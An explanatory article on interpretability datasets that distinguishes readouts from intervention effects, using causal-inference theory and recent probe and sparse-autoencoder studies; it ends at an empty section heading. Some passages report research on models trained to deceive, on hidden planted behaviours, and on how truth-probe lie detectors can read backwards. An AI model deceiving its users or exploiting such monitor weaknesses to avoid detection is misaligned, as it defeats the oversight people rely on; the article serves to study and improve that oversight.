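# Keeping observational and interventional evidence apart in interpretability datasets

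## What a readout is and what an intervention effect is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Researchers publish many of their results on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as datasets and searchable websites. Each entry describes one small piece of a model's internals with a few numbers and a line of text. Neuronpedia, a public website of this kind, lets users search 50 million entries.

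Interpretability datasets contain two main kinds of numbers. A *readout* comes from recording the model while it runs undisturbed, for example how strongly some internal quantity responds to French text. An *intervention effect* comes from deliberately changing that quantity and measuring how the output changes. Readouts are observational evidence and intervention effects are interventional evidence. The two can disagree because an internal quantity can correlate with a behaviour without influencing it. This matters because researchers usually find a promising quantity through readouts and then use it to intervene. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional".

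### Recording a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called its *activations*. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a channel shared by all the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

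A single number in the list rarely stands for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers, and call a direction that they treat as one unit a *feature*. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as something whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, define it purely geometrically and leave the meaning open. The geometric definition is safer, because the stricter one assumes what an experiment would have to show.

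Most catalogued features come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns an activation list h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder D then rebuilds h by adding up a few stored directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each stored direction is a feature, and its entry in z is the feature's activation: one feature might be active on mentions of cats and on almost nothing else. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model does with h afterwards.

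An SAE's features have numbers but no names. To name them, a program collects the passages on which a feature is most active and asks a language model for a short description. For example, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the label "phrases related to website features and user engagement" on one Neuronpedia page. A label is good to the extent that it predicts which new passages will activate the feature.

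A *probe* works the other way, from a concept to the activations. For example, a researcher takes film reviews labeled positive or negative, records the model's activations h on each, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label. In the usual linear case the prediction is σ(w·h + b), where σ converts the result to a probability and the fitted weights w define a direction. The probe's accuracy on new reviews is a readout.

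### Changing a model

All the common interventions replace an activation h with h + Δ and let the rest of the model run as usual. They differ in the edit Δ.

*Ablation* takes something out. For an SAE feature with activation z and direction d, the edit is −zd. Guo and colleagues give the model Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which it assigns the continuation "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When they ablate one feature, the probability rises to 0.403. An observational ranking had put that feature 23rd of 39, and ablating the feature in first place barely changed anything. (They chose this example afterwards, as an illustration, so it shows that such a reversal can happen and not how often.)

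*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked LLaMA-2 models whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true or false. They recorded the activations on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied these into the Chicago run one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer towards "TRUE". A group of swaps over the statement's last word and the full stop was among those that had an effect.

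*Steering* makes an edit εd, which adds a direction d at a strength ε that the researcher picks. In the same paper, Marks and Tegmark added a "truth" direction while the model processed false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and its answers shifted towards "TRUE".

An intervention effect is always a difference from a baseline. Passing activations through an SAE changes them slightly even without an edit, because the reconstruction is imperfect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each ablation with a run that encodes and decodes the activations without editing any feature, so that reconstruction error does not count as an effect of the ablated feature.

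### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as their example.

At the level of *association*, we ask whether some internal state h tends to occur with refusal. We measure this with p(y | h), the probability of output y among the runs in which h happened to occur.

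At the level of *intervention*, we ask whether setting h changes refusal. Pearl writes this as p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y when an experimenter forces h to the value h′. Rain is likely when a barometer reads low, so p(rain | low) is high, but pushing the needle down by hand, do(low), does not change the weather. In a model, the prompt that produced h may also produce the refusal by another route through the shared channel, and recordings cannot separate the two routes. When an experimenter sets h directly, h no longer depends on the prompt, so any resulting change in the output must come through h.

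The *counterfactual* level concerns one particular case, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful prompt x₀ would have refused if h had been h′. The notation for this outcome is y with the subscript h←h′, evaluated at x₀. Pearl's recipe has three steps: infer the background factors that produced the actual run, make the change, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really interventional. This seems too strict for raw activations. A network with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no randomness has no hidden background factors, so rerunning it with one activation changed appears to answer the question. The difficulty remains for concepts, as in "had the model not believed the statement", because there is no agreed account of which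 activations would then have been different.

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. Most problems in interpretability datasets involve the step from the first level to the second.

### What a truth probe's accuracy supports

Truth probes make a good test case because people want to use them as lie detectors. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements that were plainly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

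We can conclude from that figure that the truth of such statements is linearly decodable from that layer, meaning that someone with access to the activations can tell the true statements from the false. For some purposes, this is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector that reached an AUROC above 99% on a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing.) Such a detector only has to flag the behaviour at the right time, so it doesn't matter whether the quantity it monitors is a cause of the behaviour or a by-product.

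A probe's accuracy does not show that the model *uses* the direction the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark compared a probe fitted by logistic regression with a simpler one, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The two had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. The researchers then steered with each direction and scored the result from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of averages 0.77, a gap that nobody could have predicted from the accuracies alone. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the same comparison gave 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap also depends on the model.

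The probe's accuracy also doesn't establish that it measures truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should report a secret bit honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either one. Jayabahu applied such a probe to a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time. As a truth detector, it scored an AUROC of 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they clearly still contained the true answer. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the true answer from the prescribed one may not explain all of the gain. Jayabahu leaves open whether the model uses this information.

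### Why two boxes are too few

Stored numbers fall into four *evidence kinds*: observational, interventional, and two other common sorts that are neither.

| Evidence kind | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Runs the model unchanged and records it | Activation histogram, probe accuracy |
| Intervention effect | Changes something, runs the model, measures the output | Change in the probability of "Turkish" after ablation |
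| Gradient estimate | Runs the model unchanged and differentiates its output | Predicted effect of that ablation |
| Weight-derived quantity | Does arithmetic on stored weights, with no text | Output tokens a feature points towards |

Researchers use *gradient estimates* because interventions take a lot of compute. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, and ablating each one takes a separate run. A single backward pass, the procedure also used in training, gives the slope of the output F with respect to every internal quantity. Multiplying the slope by the planned edit, Δ·∇F(h), estimates the edit's effect. According to Barez and colleagues, one such method scores every connection in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass, while an older method needs a separate forward pass for each connection it tests.

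Researchers disagree about whether gradient-based attribution is observational or interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues classify it as association because it involves no intervention, while Guo and colleagues define a similar quantity as the first-order effect of a specified intervention. A gradient is more than a correlation because it comes from the model's own downstream computation, but it doesn't measure what happens when someone intervenes. For example, suppose the output is F(h) = min(h, 1) and h = 3. The slope there is zero, so the gradient estimate for ablating h is zero, yet setting h to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Gradients do better than this in real models. Guo and colleagues found that they predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91 to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. A dataset should therefore store gradient estimates as good predictions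 of intervention effects rather than as measured effects.

*Weight-derived quantities* are computed without any input text. The usual method multiplies a feature's direction by the model's final matrix to score every token, then lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. This skips the layers in between, any of which could amplify or cancel the feature's contribution. (The same multiplication applied to a recorded activation is called the logit lens, and its result is a readout.) The token list can differ from the feature's label without contradicting it, because the label describes the text that activates the feature and the list shows tokens that might follow. For example, one Neuronpedia page labels its feature "documentation links and related topics", but the feature's direction favours tokens such as "Introduction" and "Installation" and disfavours "documentation".

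In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence on the same features. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights, which requires no activations. They also ranked the features by gradient, and the top 16 in each ranking had two features in common. Ablating features that were high in both rankings flipped the model's true/false answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Ablating features that were high only in the first ranking flipped about 6%.

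Some methods have features of more than one category. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues also describe, multiplies a recorded activation by derivatives averaged over many prompts and converts the result into a list of tokens. The logit lens also produces a list of tokens, but the Jacobian lens belongs with the gradient estimates because it depends on derivatives.

Intervention effects also need to be distinguished by what the researcher changed. Joshi and colleagues list four possible targets: the input, the activations, learned representations such as SAE features, and the weights. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" in a prompt is a valid intervention, do(x := x′), but it changes thousands of activations at once. If a feature becomes active after the swap, we know that the prompt influences the feature, but not whether the feature influences the answer. Testing that requires changing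 the feature while keeping the prompt fixed, as in the patching experiment. Datasets built from pairs of contrasting prompts are easy to misread on this point because they contain a real intervention, but on the input rather than the model's internals.

### One feature page

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model misleads its users, and opens the page for a single feature. The feature is labeled "concealing information from someone". A histogram shows that it is active on 0.4% of tokens. The text that activates it most strongly comes from spy novels, and its top output tokens include "secret" and "pretend". In a steering experiment also shown on the page, somebody added the feature's direction at many times its normal strength, and the model gave an evasive answer to a question about its instructions.

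The auditor writes: "The model has a deception feature, active in 0.4% of text, which causes it to mislead users."

The phrase "deception feature" comes from a label that a language model wrote after seeing the spy novels. The 0.4% figure is a readout. The token list is calculated from weights and only makes the other claims sound plausible. The word "causes" is based on one steering run, at a strength the feature may never reach by itself. Nobody has yet taken a conversation in which the model misled a user, ablated the feature, and checked whether the answer changed.

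## What activation records can and cannot determine about an intervention

The auditor who found the "concealing information" feature had several readouts but no ablation. Readouts on more text, or a better statistic for summarising them, would not in general have shown what an ablation would do. A model small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### Two features with identical records

Suppose a concept C is present (C = 1) in half of all prompts and absent (C = 0) in the rest. Two features, A and B, both equal C. The model computes its output from B alone, as y = 2B. Every row a researcher records from this model will have (A, B, y) equal to either (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 2).

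| C | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Columns A and B are identical, so every readout is the same for both features. Each has a correlation of 1 with the output, and a line fitted to the output against either feature has a slope of 2.

Now the researcher ablates each feature by setting it to zero. With A at zero, B still equals C, and the mean output stays at 1. With B at zero, the output is always 0, so the mean falls to 0. The intervention effects are 0 for A and −1 for B.

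Many other models would produce the same table. One is y = 2A, for which the two effects would swap. More generally, any model y = aA + bB with a + b = 2 fits the table, and ablating A changes its mean output by −a/2. With a = 10 and b = −8, ablating A lowers the mean by 5 and ablating B raises it by 4. Recording another million prompts would not distinguish these models, because it would only repeat the same two rows.

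The table does determine the effect of one intervention, which is zeroing A and B together. Every prompt then ends up in the state A = B = 0, which also occurs naturally and has an output of 0, so the mean output falls by 1 whatever a and b are. A researcher can therefore sometimes predict an intervention's effect from recordings, provided the recordings already contain the edited state.

### Identification

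Statisticians say that the separate effects of A and B are not *identified* by the table. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give the standard definition. Take a causal question Q, some data with distribution P, and a diagram of which variables may influence which. Q is identifiable if any two models M₁ and M₂ that fit the diagram and generate the same data also give the same answer:

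P₁ = P₂ implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

The models y = 2A and y = 2B fail this test because they generate the same table but predict different effects of ablating A. A larger sample would not identify the effect, since more data only improves the estimate of P, and P is already known exactly here.

Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for the set of hypotheses that a given way of interacting with a model cannot tell apart. In the toy model, the class contains every pair (a, b) that sums to 2. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up doesn't reveal which is which, but a magnet does. An ablation similarly distinguishes the pairs in the toy model.

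The toy model is typical of causal models, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that observational data leave some interventional questions open for almost all causal models, where "almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero. The theorem concerns the whole set of interventional questions, so the data can still answer particular ones, such as the double ablation. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats a finite case without randomness, like the toy model, and works out how far from the observed data an experimenter has to go to tell observationally equivalent models apart.

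Bareinboim and colleagues prove their theorem for variables with finitely many values. A more direct result applies to a language model's activations, which are long lists of real numbers.

### Edits that leave the recorded span

Guo and colleagues consider a group of prompts that share a task, a correct answer and a length in tokens. H stands for the activations at one layer on such a prompt, at every token position after the first. F(H) is the output, in their case the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H), and its first-order effect, averaged over the prompts, is

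α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

This is the average of the gradient estimates for the individual prompts. Guo and colleagues call it the *intervention attribution* and make it their estimand, the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate.

V is the set of all directions we can build by combining differences between pairs of activations that the prompts produce. The toy model has only one difference, (1, 1), so V is the diagonal along which A and B rise and fall together. ū is the average edit.

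If ū lies outside V, the same recordings are compatible with every real value of α(Δ) (Proposition 1), so they determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

The proof constructs a rival model. Choose a direction ζ perpendicular to everything in V, pick any recorded activation x₁, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

For a recorded activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. The rival therefore has the same output as the original on every recorded prompt, and every correlation, rank test, difference of means and probe coefficient stays the same. But its gradient is the original's plus ζ everywhere, which shifts the attribution by ū·ζ. Rescaling or reversing ζ can give the attribution any value. The effect of the full intervention shifts by the same amount, so the problem isn't limited to first-order effects. In the toy model, ζ is t(1, −1) for some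 number t. The average edit from ablating A is (−½, 0), so the shift is −t/2, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a = t.

Assuming the network is smooth does not rule out such a difference. The added term has a constant slope, so it satisfies any limit on how quickly the gradient may change.

The proposition depends on one substantial assumption, that if F is a possible response, then F plus any linear function is also possible. Someone who knew the rest of the network would reject this, because they would have only one candidate for F. The assumption is reasonable for someone who has the recordings but knows nothing else about the downstream computation, as is true of most users of a published dataset.

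In the prompt groups that Guo and colleagues evaluated, the median share of a steering edit's length outside the span V was at least 99.94% for all four models. This share was so high largely because no group had more than 11 prompts. A group of n prompts can span at most n − 1 directions, while even GPT-2, the smallest of the models, has 768 numbers per token. With millions of passages, the recordings might well span the whole space, and Proposition 1 would then no longer apply.

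Even a full span would not be enough to determine an intervention's effect. Suppose the activation is a single number, always −1 or 1, and the output equals the activation in both cases. V is then the entire line, but F(x) = x and F(x) = x³ both fit the recordings, with slopes of 1 and 3 at the recorded points. To choose between them, a researcher needs recordings close to the states the intervention will produce, and natural prompts may not supply them.

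### Three reasons a probe mispredicts an intervention

A regression gives a prediction of how much the output will change, which a correlation or a ranking does not. The prediction is the slope of a straight line fitted to the output against a feature's activation, multiplied by the average edit. Guo and colleagues call this the *probe-implied change*, ρ(Δ). For ablating A in the toy model, it is 2 × (−½) = −1, although the true effect is 0.

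Their Theorem 1 splits the difference between this forecast and the attribution into three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

Here s is the Stein residual, c the omitted-variable term and e the edit-gradient covariance. The equation is exact, and each term can be isolated in a small example. The table uses the toy model for c and two examples from Guo and colleagues for s and e. The actual effects in the table come from carrying out each edit in full.

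| Activation | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Actual effect | Term responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| A = B = C | 2B | Set A to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | c = −1 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ | e = −½ |

**Stein residual.** A regression line connects points that may be far apart, whereas a gradient is the slope at each point. For x³, the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The regression slope and the gradient are equal when the response is a straight line. When the activations are Gaussian, the regression slope equals the average gradient, by a result of the statistician Charles Stein. SAE features are zero most of the time, so their activations are far from Gaussian.

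**Omitted-variable term.** In the recordings, A never rises without B, so the slope fitted to A includes the effect of B. Ablating A leaves B unchanged. The term c is the dot product of the model's gradient with the difference between the recorded pattern of change and the change the intervention makes. In the toy model, the recorded pattern is (−½, −½) and the edit is (−½, 0), so the difference is (0, −½). The gradient is (0, 2), which gives c = −1. Economists call this error omitted-variable bias. It is a realistic worry for SAEs because training can spread one concept over several features whose activations depend on each other.

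The omitted variable can also be the same feature at another token. Suppose a probe reads only the last token of each prompt, and a feature is active only on earlier tokens. Ablating the feature doesn't change anything the probe reads, so the probe-implied change is zero, however large the attribution is.

**Edit-gradient covariance.** Steering adds the same vector every time, but an ablation removes whatever activation is present, so the edit varies between prompts. The model's sensitivity may vary with it. In the third example, prompts with activation 0 have an edit of 0 and a slope of 0, while prompts with activation 2 have an edit of −2 and a slope of 1. The average of the products is −1, the product of the averages is −1 × ½ = −½, and e is the difference between the two.

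The covariance between activation and gradient can be large for features that are rarely active. A feature that is active at constant strength on 1% of prompts has a standard deviation about ten times its mean. If the gradient's standard deviation equals its mean, a correlation of only 0.2 between activation and gradient makes the covariance about twice as large as the product of the averages. A dataset therefore has to store the average product of activation and gradient, because the attribution of an ablation can't be computed from the mean activation and mean gradient alone.

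The actual effects show a limit of the theorem. Adding 1 to the activation in the x³ example raises the output by 4 on average, which neither forecast gets right. In the third example the probe is exactly right and the attribution is twice too large. The reason is the same as for the double ablation: setting x to 0 produces a state that the recordings already contain. Theorem 1 accounts for the disagreement between two forecasts, and only experiments can establish which of them is usually closer. (In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, it was the gradient by a wide margin.)

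Every term in the equation except ρ requires gradients. A researcher can compute all the terms with one backward pass per prompt and see where a probe goes wrong. Someone with only the recordings can compute the forecast but not its error.

### Who holds the weights

None of these limits applies to someone who has the model itself. Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can compute or simulate the answer to any causal question. They have in mind sciences such as Newtonian physics, and consider complete knowledge of the mechanisms essentially hopeless in many practical settings. Neural networks are unusual because researchers can measure and manipulate their low-level variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. Nobody can do this with the weather, a brain or an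 economy. In the toy model, a person can answer every question by reading the line of code y = 2B.

A researcher building a dataset can measure an unidentified effect with one more run, which takes little compute. The gradient analyses by Guo and colleagues, for example, took at most about two GPU-hours per model and analysis.

Later users of the dataset may not be able to run the intervention themselves. Suppose an entry's only evidence about a feature is its correlation with refusal. If the weights are public and the entry names the exact model, SAE, layer and prompts, a user can load the model and ablate the feature. If the developer keeps the weights private or has withdrawn the model, the user is in much the same position as an epidemiologist with survey data. For example, an outside auditor who receives a table of activations from a company cannot settle the questions that the recordings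 leave open, even though an employee of the company could have settled them in an afternoon.

Access to the weights gives exact answers to questions about exact edits, but not to questions about concepts such as an intention to deceive. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that an account in terms of vectors and weights is complete but doesn't give people the understanding they want. Guo and colleagues likewise leave aside whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or is its only mechanism.

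### Combining recordings with experiments

A typical dataset has readouts for every feature and intervention effects for a few, if any. Medicine and economics have a developed theory of how to combine the two kinds of evidence, called *data fusion*. Bareinboim and Pearl describe each dataset by the population it comes from, whether the researchers observed or experimented, and how they drew the sample. Researchers then look for a formula that expresses the effect they want using only quantities that the datasets supply. For questions that researchers can pose with causal diagrams, there are procedures that find such a formula whenever one exists. If there is none, more data of the same kind will not determine the effect.

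**Adjustment.** The simplest formula uses observational data alone. To find the effect of x on y, compare cases that have the same value of some third variable z, then average over how common each value of z is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z

The variable z must block every non-causal route between x and y, and x must not influence z. Take the toy model again, but let A differ from C at random on 1% of prompts. Setting A to zero leaves the mean output at 1, but the mean among prompts where A is already 0 is 0.02. Adjusting for B gives the correct answer. The mean output is 0 when A = 0 and B = 0, and 2 when A = 0 and B = 1. Each value of B has probability ½, so the adjusted mean is 1.

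That calculation depends entirely on the few prompts with A = 0 and B = 1. The original toy model has no such prompts, so the formula would require an average over an empty set. *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations* (2020) notes that the classic identification results assume every combination of values has a positive probability. The calculation also depends on the diagram. If A were in an earlier layer and the model computed B from it, holding B fixed would hide a real effect of A.

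If a researcher records all the activations of a language model's layer at every token, the prompt can influence the output only through those activations. This rules out an unmeasured common cause, which is usually the greatest worry in medicine. The remaining problem is a lack of overlap. When two features always occur together, the records contain no cases of one without the other, so adjustment cannot separate their effects. A public page that shows one feature at a time has both problems because it omits the other features.

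Sometimes researchers can't manipulate the variable they care about but can manipulate one that influences it. Bareinboim and Pearl give the example of cholesterol and heart disease. Nobody can set a person's cholesterol directly, but a trial can randomise diet. Such a trial identifies the effect of cholesterol only if diet affects the heart solely through cholesterol and a further condition about common causes holds.

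Datasets of contrasting prompts have the same structure, with the prompt in place of diet and a feature in place of cholesterol. An entire layer would satisfy the condition, but a single feature almost never does, because the prompt also affects the output through thousands of other features.

**Transport.** Experiments on one population can also inform predictions about another. If the populations differ only in how common each value of z is, the formula is

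P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over z

where the asterisk marks the new population. The experiment supplies the effect for each value of z, and plain observation supplies the new frequencies.

Activation records can help estimate an intervention's average effect by showing how often a feature is active. Suppose that ablating the feature lowers the probability of refusal by 0.30 on prompts where it is active, and has no effect where it is inactive because there is nothing to remove. If the feature is active on half of the test prompts, the average reduction is 0.15. If it is active on 2% of ordinary conversations, the expected reduction there is 0.006. The 2% is a weight in this calculation, not evidence that the feature has an effect.

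The formula is valid only if the effect on active prompts is the same in both populations. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind rely on a stability condition like this one, often without stating it. For a language model, anyone with the weights can check the condition by running the ablation on a sample of ordinary conversations.

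The most common way to merge studies is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Bareinboim and Pearl object that this tends to blur the differences in design instead of exploiting them. The toy model shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that, with some noise added, the recordings predict an effect of −1 for ablating A with a standard error of 0.01, and a small ablation experiment finds 0 with a standard error of 0.1. Weighting by inverse variance gives a pooled estimate of −0.99. Readouts are easy to collect in large numbers, so estimates based on them will often have smaller standard errors than the experiments and dominate the average.

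### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Armendariz and Huber (2026), in *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies*, work with three assumptions: unconfoundedness, common support (or overlap), and effect homogeneity. Unconfoundedness means that cases with the same recorded characteristics do not differ in any hidden way related to the treatment. Effect homogeneity means that the effect for a given kind of case is the same in every study. The paper also assumes that treating one case doesn't affect another, which holds when a model with fixed weights processes each prompt in a separate run.

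Researchers can easily check overlap from recordings, by counting the prompts on which one feature is active without the feature that usually accompanies it, or by computing how much of an edit lies outside the recorded span. Testing the other two assumptions requires experiments. If observational and experimental estimates agree, both assumptions look sound. If they disagree, either assumption could be wrong, so Armendariz and Huber suggest first comparing the experiments with each other, and bringing in the observational data only if the experiments agree. Any remaining disagreement then points to confounding.

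Such a test is pointless for a single feature, because it requires the ablation, which makes the forecast unnecessary. It becomes useful for a large dataset. A researcher with 16,000 features could ablate 500 chosen at random and compare the results with the predictions from the readouts. Armendariz and Huber survey several methods that would suit this. One uses the observational data only if they pass a comparison with the trial. Another, by Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), uses the trial to learn a correction for the observational estimates. Neither seems to have an established counterpart in interpretability. The choice of features would matter, because a correction learned from the 500 most strongly correlated features might not hold for the rest.

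Even a few ablations may be valuable. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) varied the proportion of interventional data in simulations with a hidden common cause, and recovery of the true effect improved sharply as that proportion grew, especially when the hidden cause was strong. Real effects may be harder to recover than simulated ones. Armendariz and Huber cite a study of two large medical trials in which individual effects estimated by machine learning did not replicate from one trial to the other, even though randomisation had ruled out confounding.

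All of these methods depend on "the treatment" being the same in every study. This is easy to ensure for edits to activations, because researchers can write down the edit as a vector and share it. It is harder for edits to prompts. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses experiments that change a patient's gender in a medical question to see whether a model's answer changes. The new wording also alters the grammar and the word statistics, so the experiment changes several things at once, and "the effect of gender" has no unique value. Two datasets could both report that effect from sound experiments and still contain measurements of different quantities.

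## Experiments that measure both on the same features

A readout can predict an intervention's effect well enough to be useful without determining it, just as a person's height helps predict their weight. Researchers can test how well correlations, probe weights and activation statistics predict intervention effects in real models by measuring both on the same features. Most studies that do so date from 2025 and 2026. They use fairly small open models, usually examine one or two layers of each, and mostly use tasks with very short answers.

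On this evidence, readouts are useful for finding candidate features, but they predict poorly how much a feature matters and get the direction of its effect wrong too often to be reliable. Gradient estimates do much better, at least for modest edits to a single feature.

### Forecasting an ablation

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer, and 8,828 short prompts from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, completing an antonym or adding two numbers. They selected features on four fifths of the prompts and took measurements on the rest. Their selection method, FDFI, scores a feature's importance using only recorded activations and outputs, so its scores are readouts. They then ablated the selected features one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the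 correct answer, about 43,000 times in all.

They forecast the effect of every ablation in two ways. The first forecast was the probe-implied change defined earlier, here with a slope fitted to the feature's score at the last token. The second was a gradient estimate from the same prompt. The table shows how often each forecast had the right sign, counting only ablations that had an effect, and how closely each correlated with the measured effects.

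| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe got the sign right only 17 to 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues count a forecast of zero as wrong. A last-token probe forecasts zero whenever the feature is inactive on the last token. In the two Gemma models, nearly 30% of the selected features were never active there, although their gradient estimates were not negligible. The errors therefore include forecasts of zero as well as forecasts with the wrong sign.

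The paper's counts allow a comparison that is fairer to the probe, limited to the 331 pairs of a feature and a task for which both forecasts of the average effect exceeded a small threshold. The two forecasts had the same sign in 217 of these pairs (66%). This compares the forecasts with each other, not with the ablation, but the gradient's sign is nearly always right. Where the signs agreed, the probe's forecast was typically 7.5 to 11 times larger than the gradient's.

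Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to each feature's average over all the tokens in a prompt. This removed nearly all the empty forecasts, but the sign still differed from that of the gradient estimate in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

Some of this disagreement is noise. The researchers fitted slopes within groups of at most 11 prompts, and a slope that is mostly noise has a random sign. So they also looked at the cases in which both the slope and the gradient differed clearly from zero, this time for steering at the last token. The signs were opposite in 27 of 141 cases, and in 22 of 80 in a second set of features chosen for their steep slopes. These are probably the fairest figures for a well-measured readout, which points in the wrong direction for roughly 19 to 28% of features.

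Across the four models, the median gradient was 2.8 to 4.6% of the slope. Noise does not explain this difference. Guo and colleagues simulated what they would have seen if the two were equal and the slope was noisy, and none of 20,000 simulations for any model produced a ratio that small. A strong correlation between a feature and a behaviour gives a reasonable basis for guessing the direction of an intervention's effect, but little basis for guessing its size.

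### How far to trust a gradient estimate

For the Gemma models, the correlations in the table are much lower than one might expect from the sign figures. Gradient estimates for these models reliably predict whether an ablation raises or lowers the probability of the answer, but only roughly predict by how much.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues first steered each feature by a quarter of the standard deviation of its score. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 features they tried, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.00 in every model. But edits this small typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the test does little more than check the arithmetic.

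Stronger steering is a more informative test of the gradient estimate. When the researchers pushed each FDFI-selected feature by an amount equal to its highest recorded activation, the gradient had the right sign for 95 to 98% of features, and the estimate was off by more than half for 4 to 24%. At five times that strength, the estimate was off by more than half for 65 to 74%. A gradient estimate is therefore weak evidence about the effect of steering at many times a feature's normal strength, as on the feature page described earlier.

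Summed estimates for several features are less dependable than estimates for single features. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed estimates for two sets of ten features both predicted a rise in the probability of "Italian", but ablating the sets lowered it from 0.622 to 0.562 for one set and 0.593 for the other. Guo and colleagues also picked this example afterwards. Across whole tasks, the gradient forecasts for sets were still more accurate than the probe forecasts in all four models.

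A result from Tiwari and colleagues seems to contradict this. They ranked the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B by gradient and ablated the top 16, which flipped the model's true/false answer on only 5.4% of statements. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with a truth probe flipped a similar share, 6.1%, while ablating random features flipped 0.8%.

This is probably because the two papers ranked features by different quantities. A gradient estimate multiplies the slope by the size of the edit, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used the average absolute slope alone. By that measure, a feature can rank first because the model would be very sensitive to it, even if it is almost never active and ablating it does nothing. Because the measure ignores sign, a set can also contain features whose effects cancel. Tiwari and colleagues mention both possibilities. A dataset might reasonably label either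 quantity "gradient", but the two can differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of an ablation.

### Choosing which features to change

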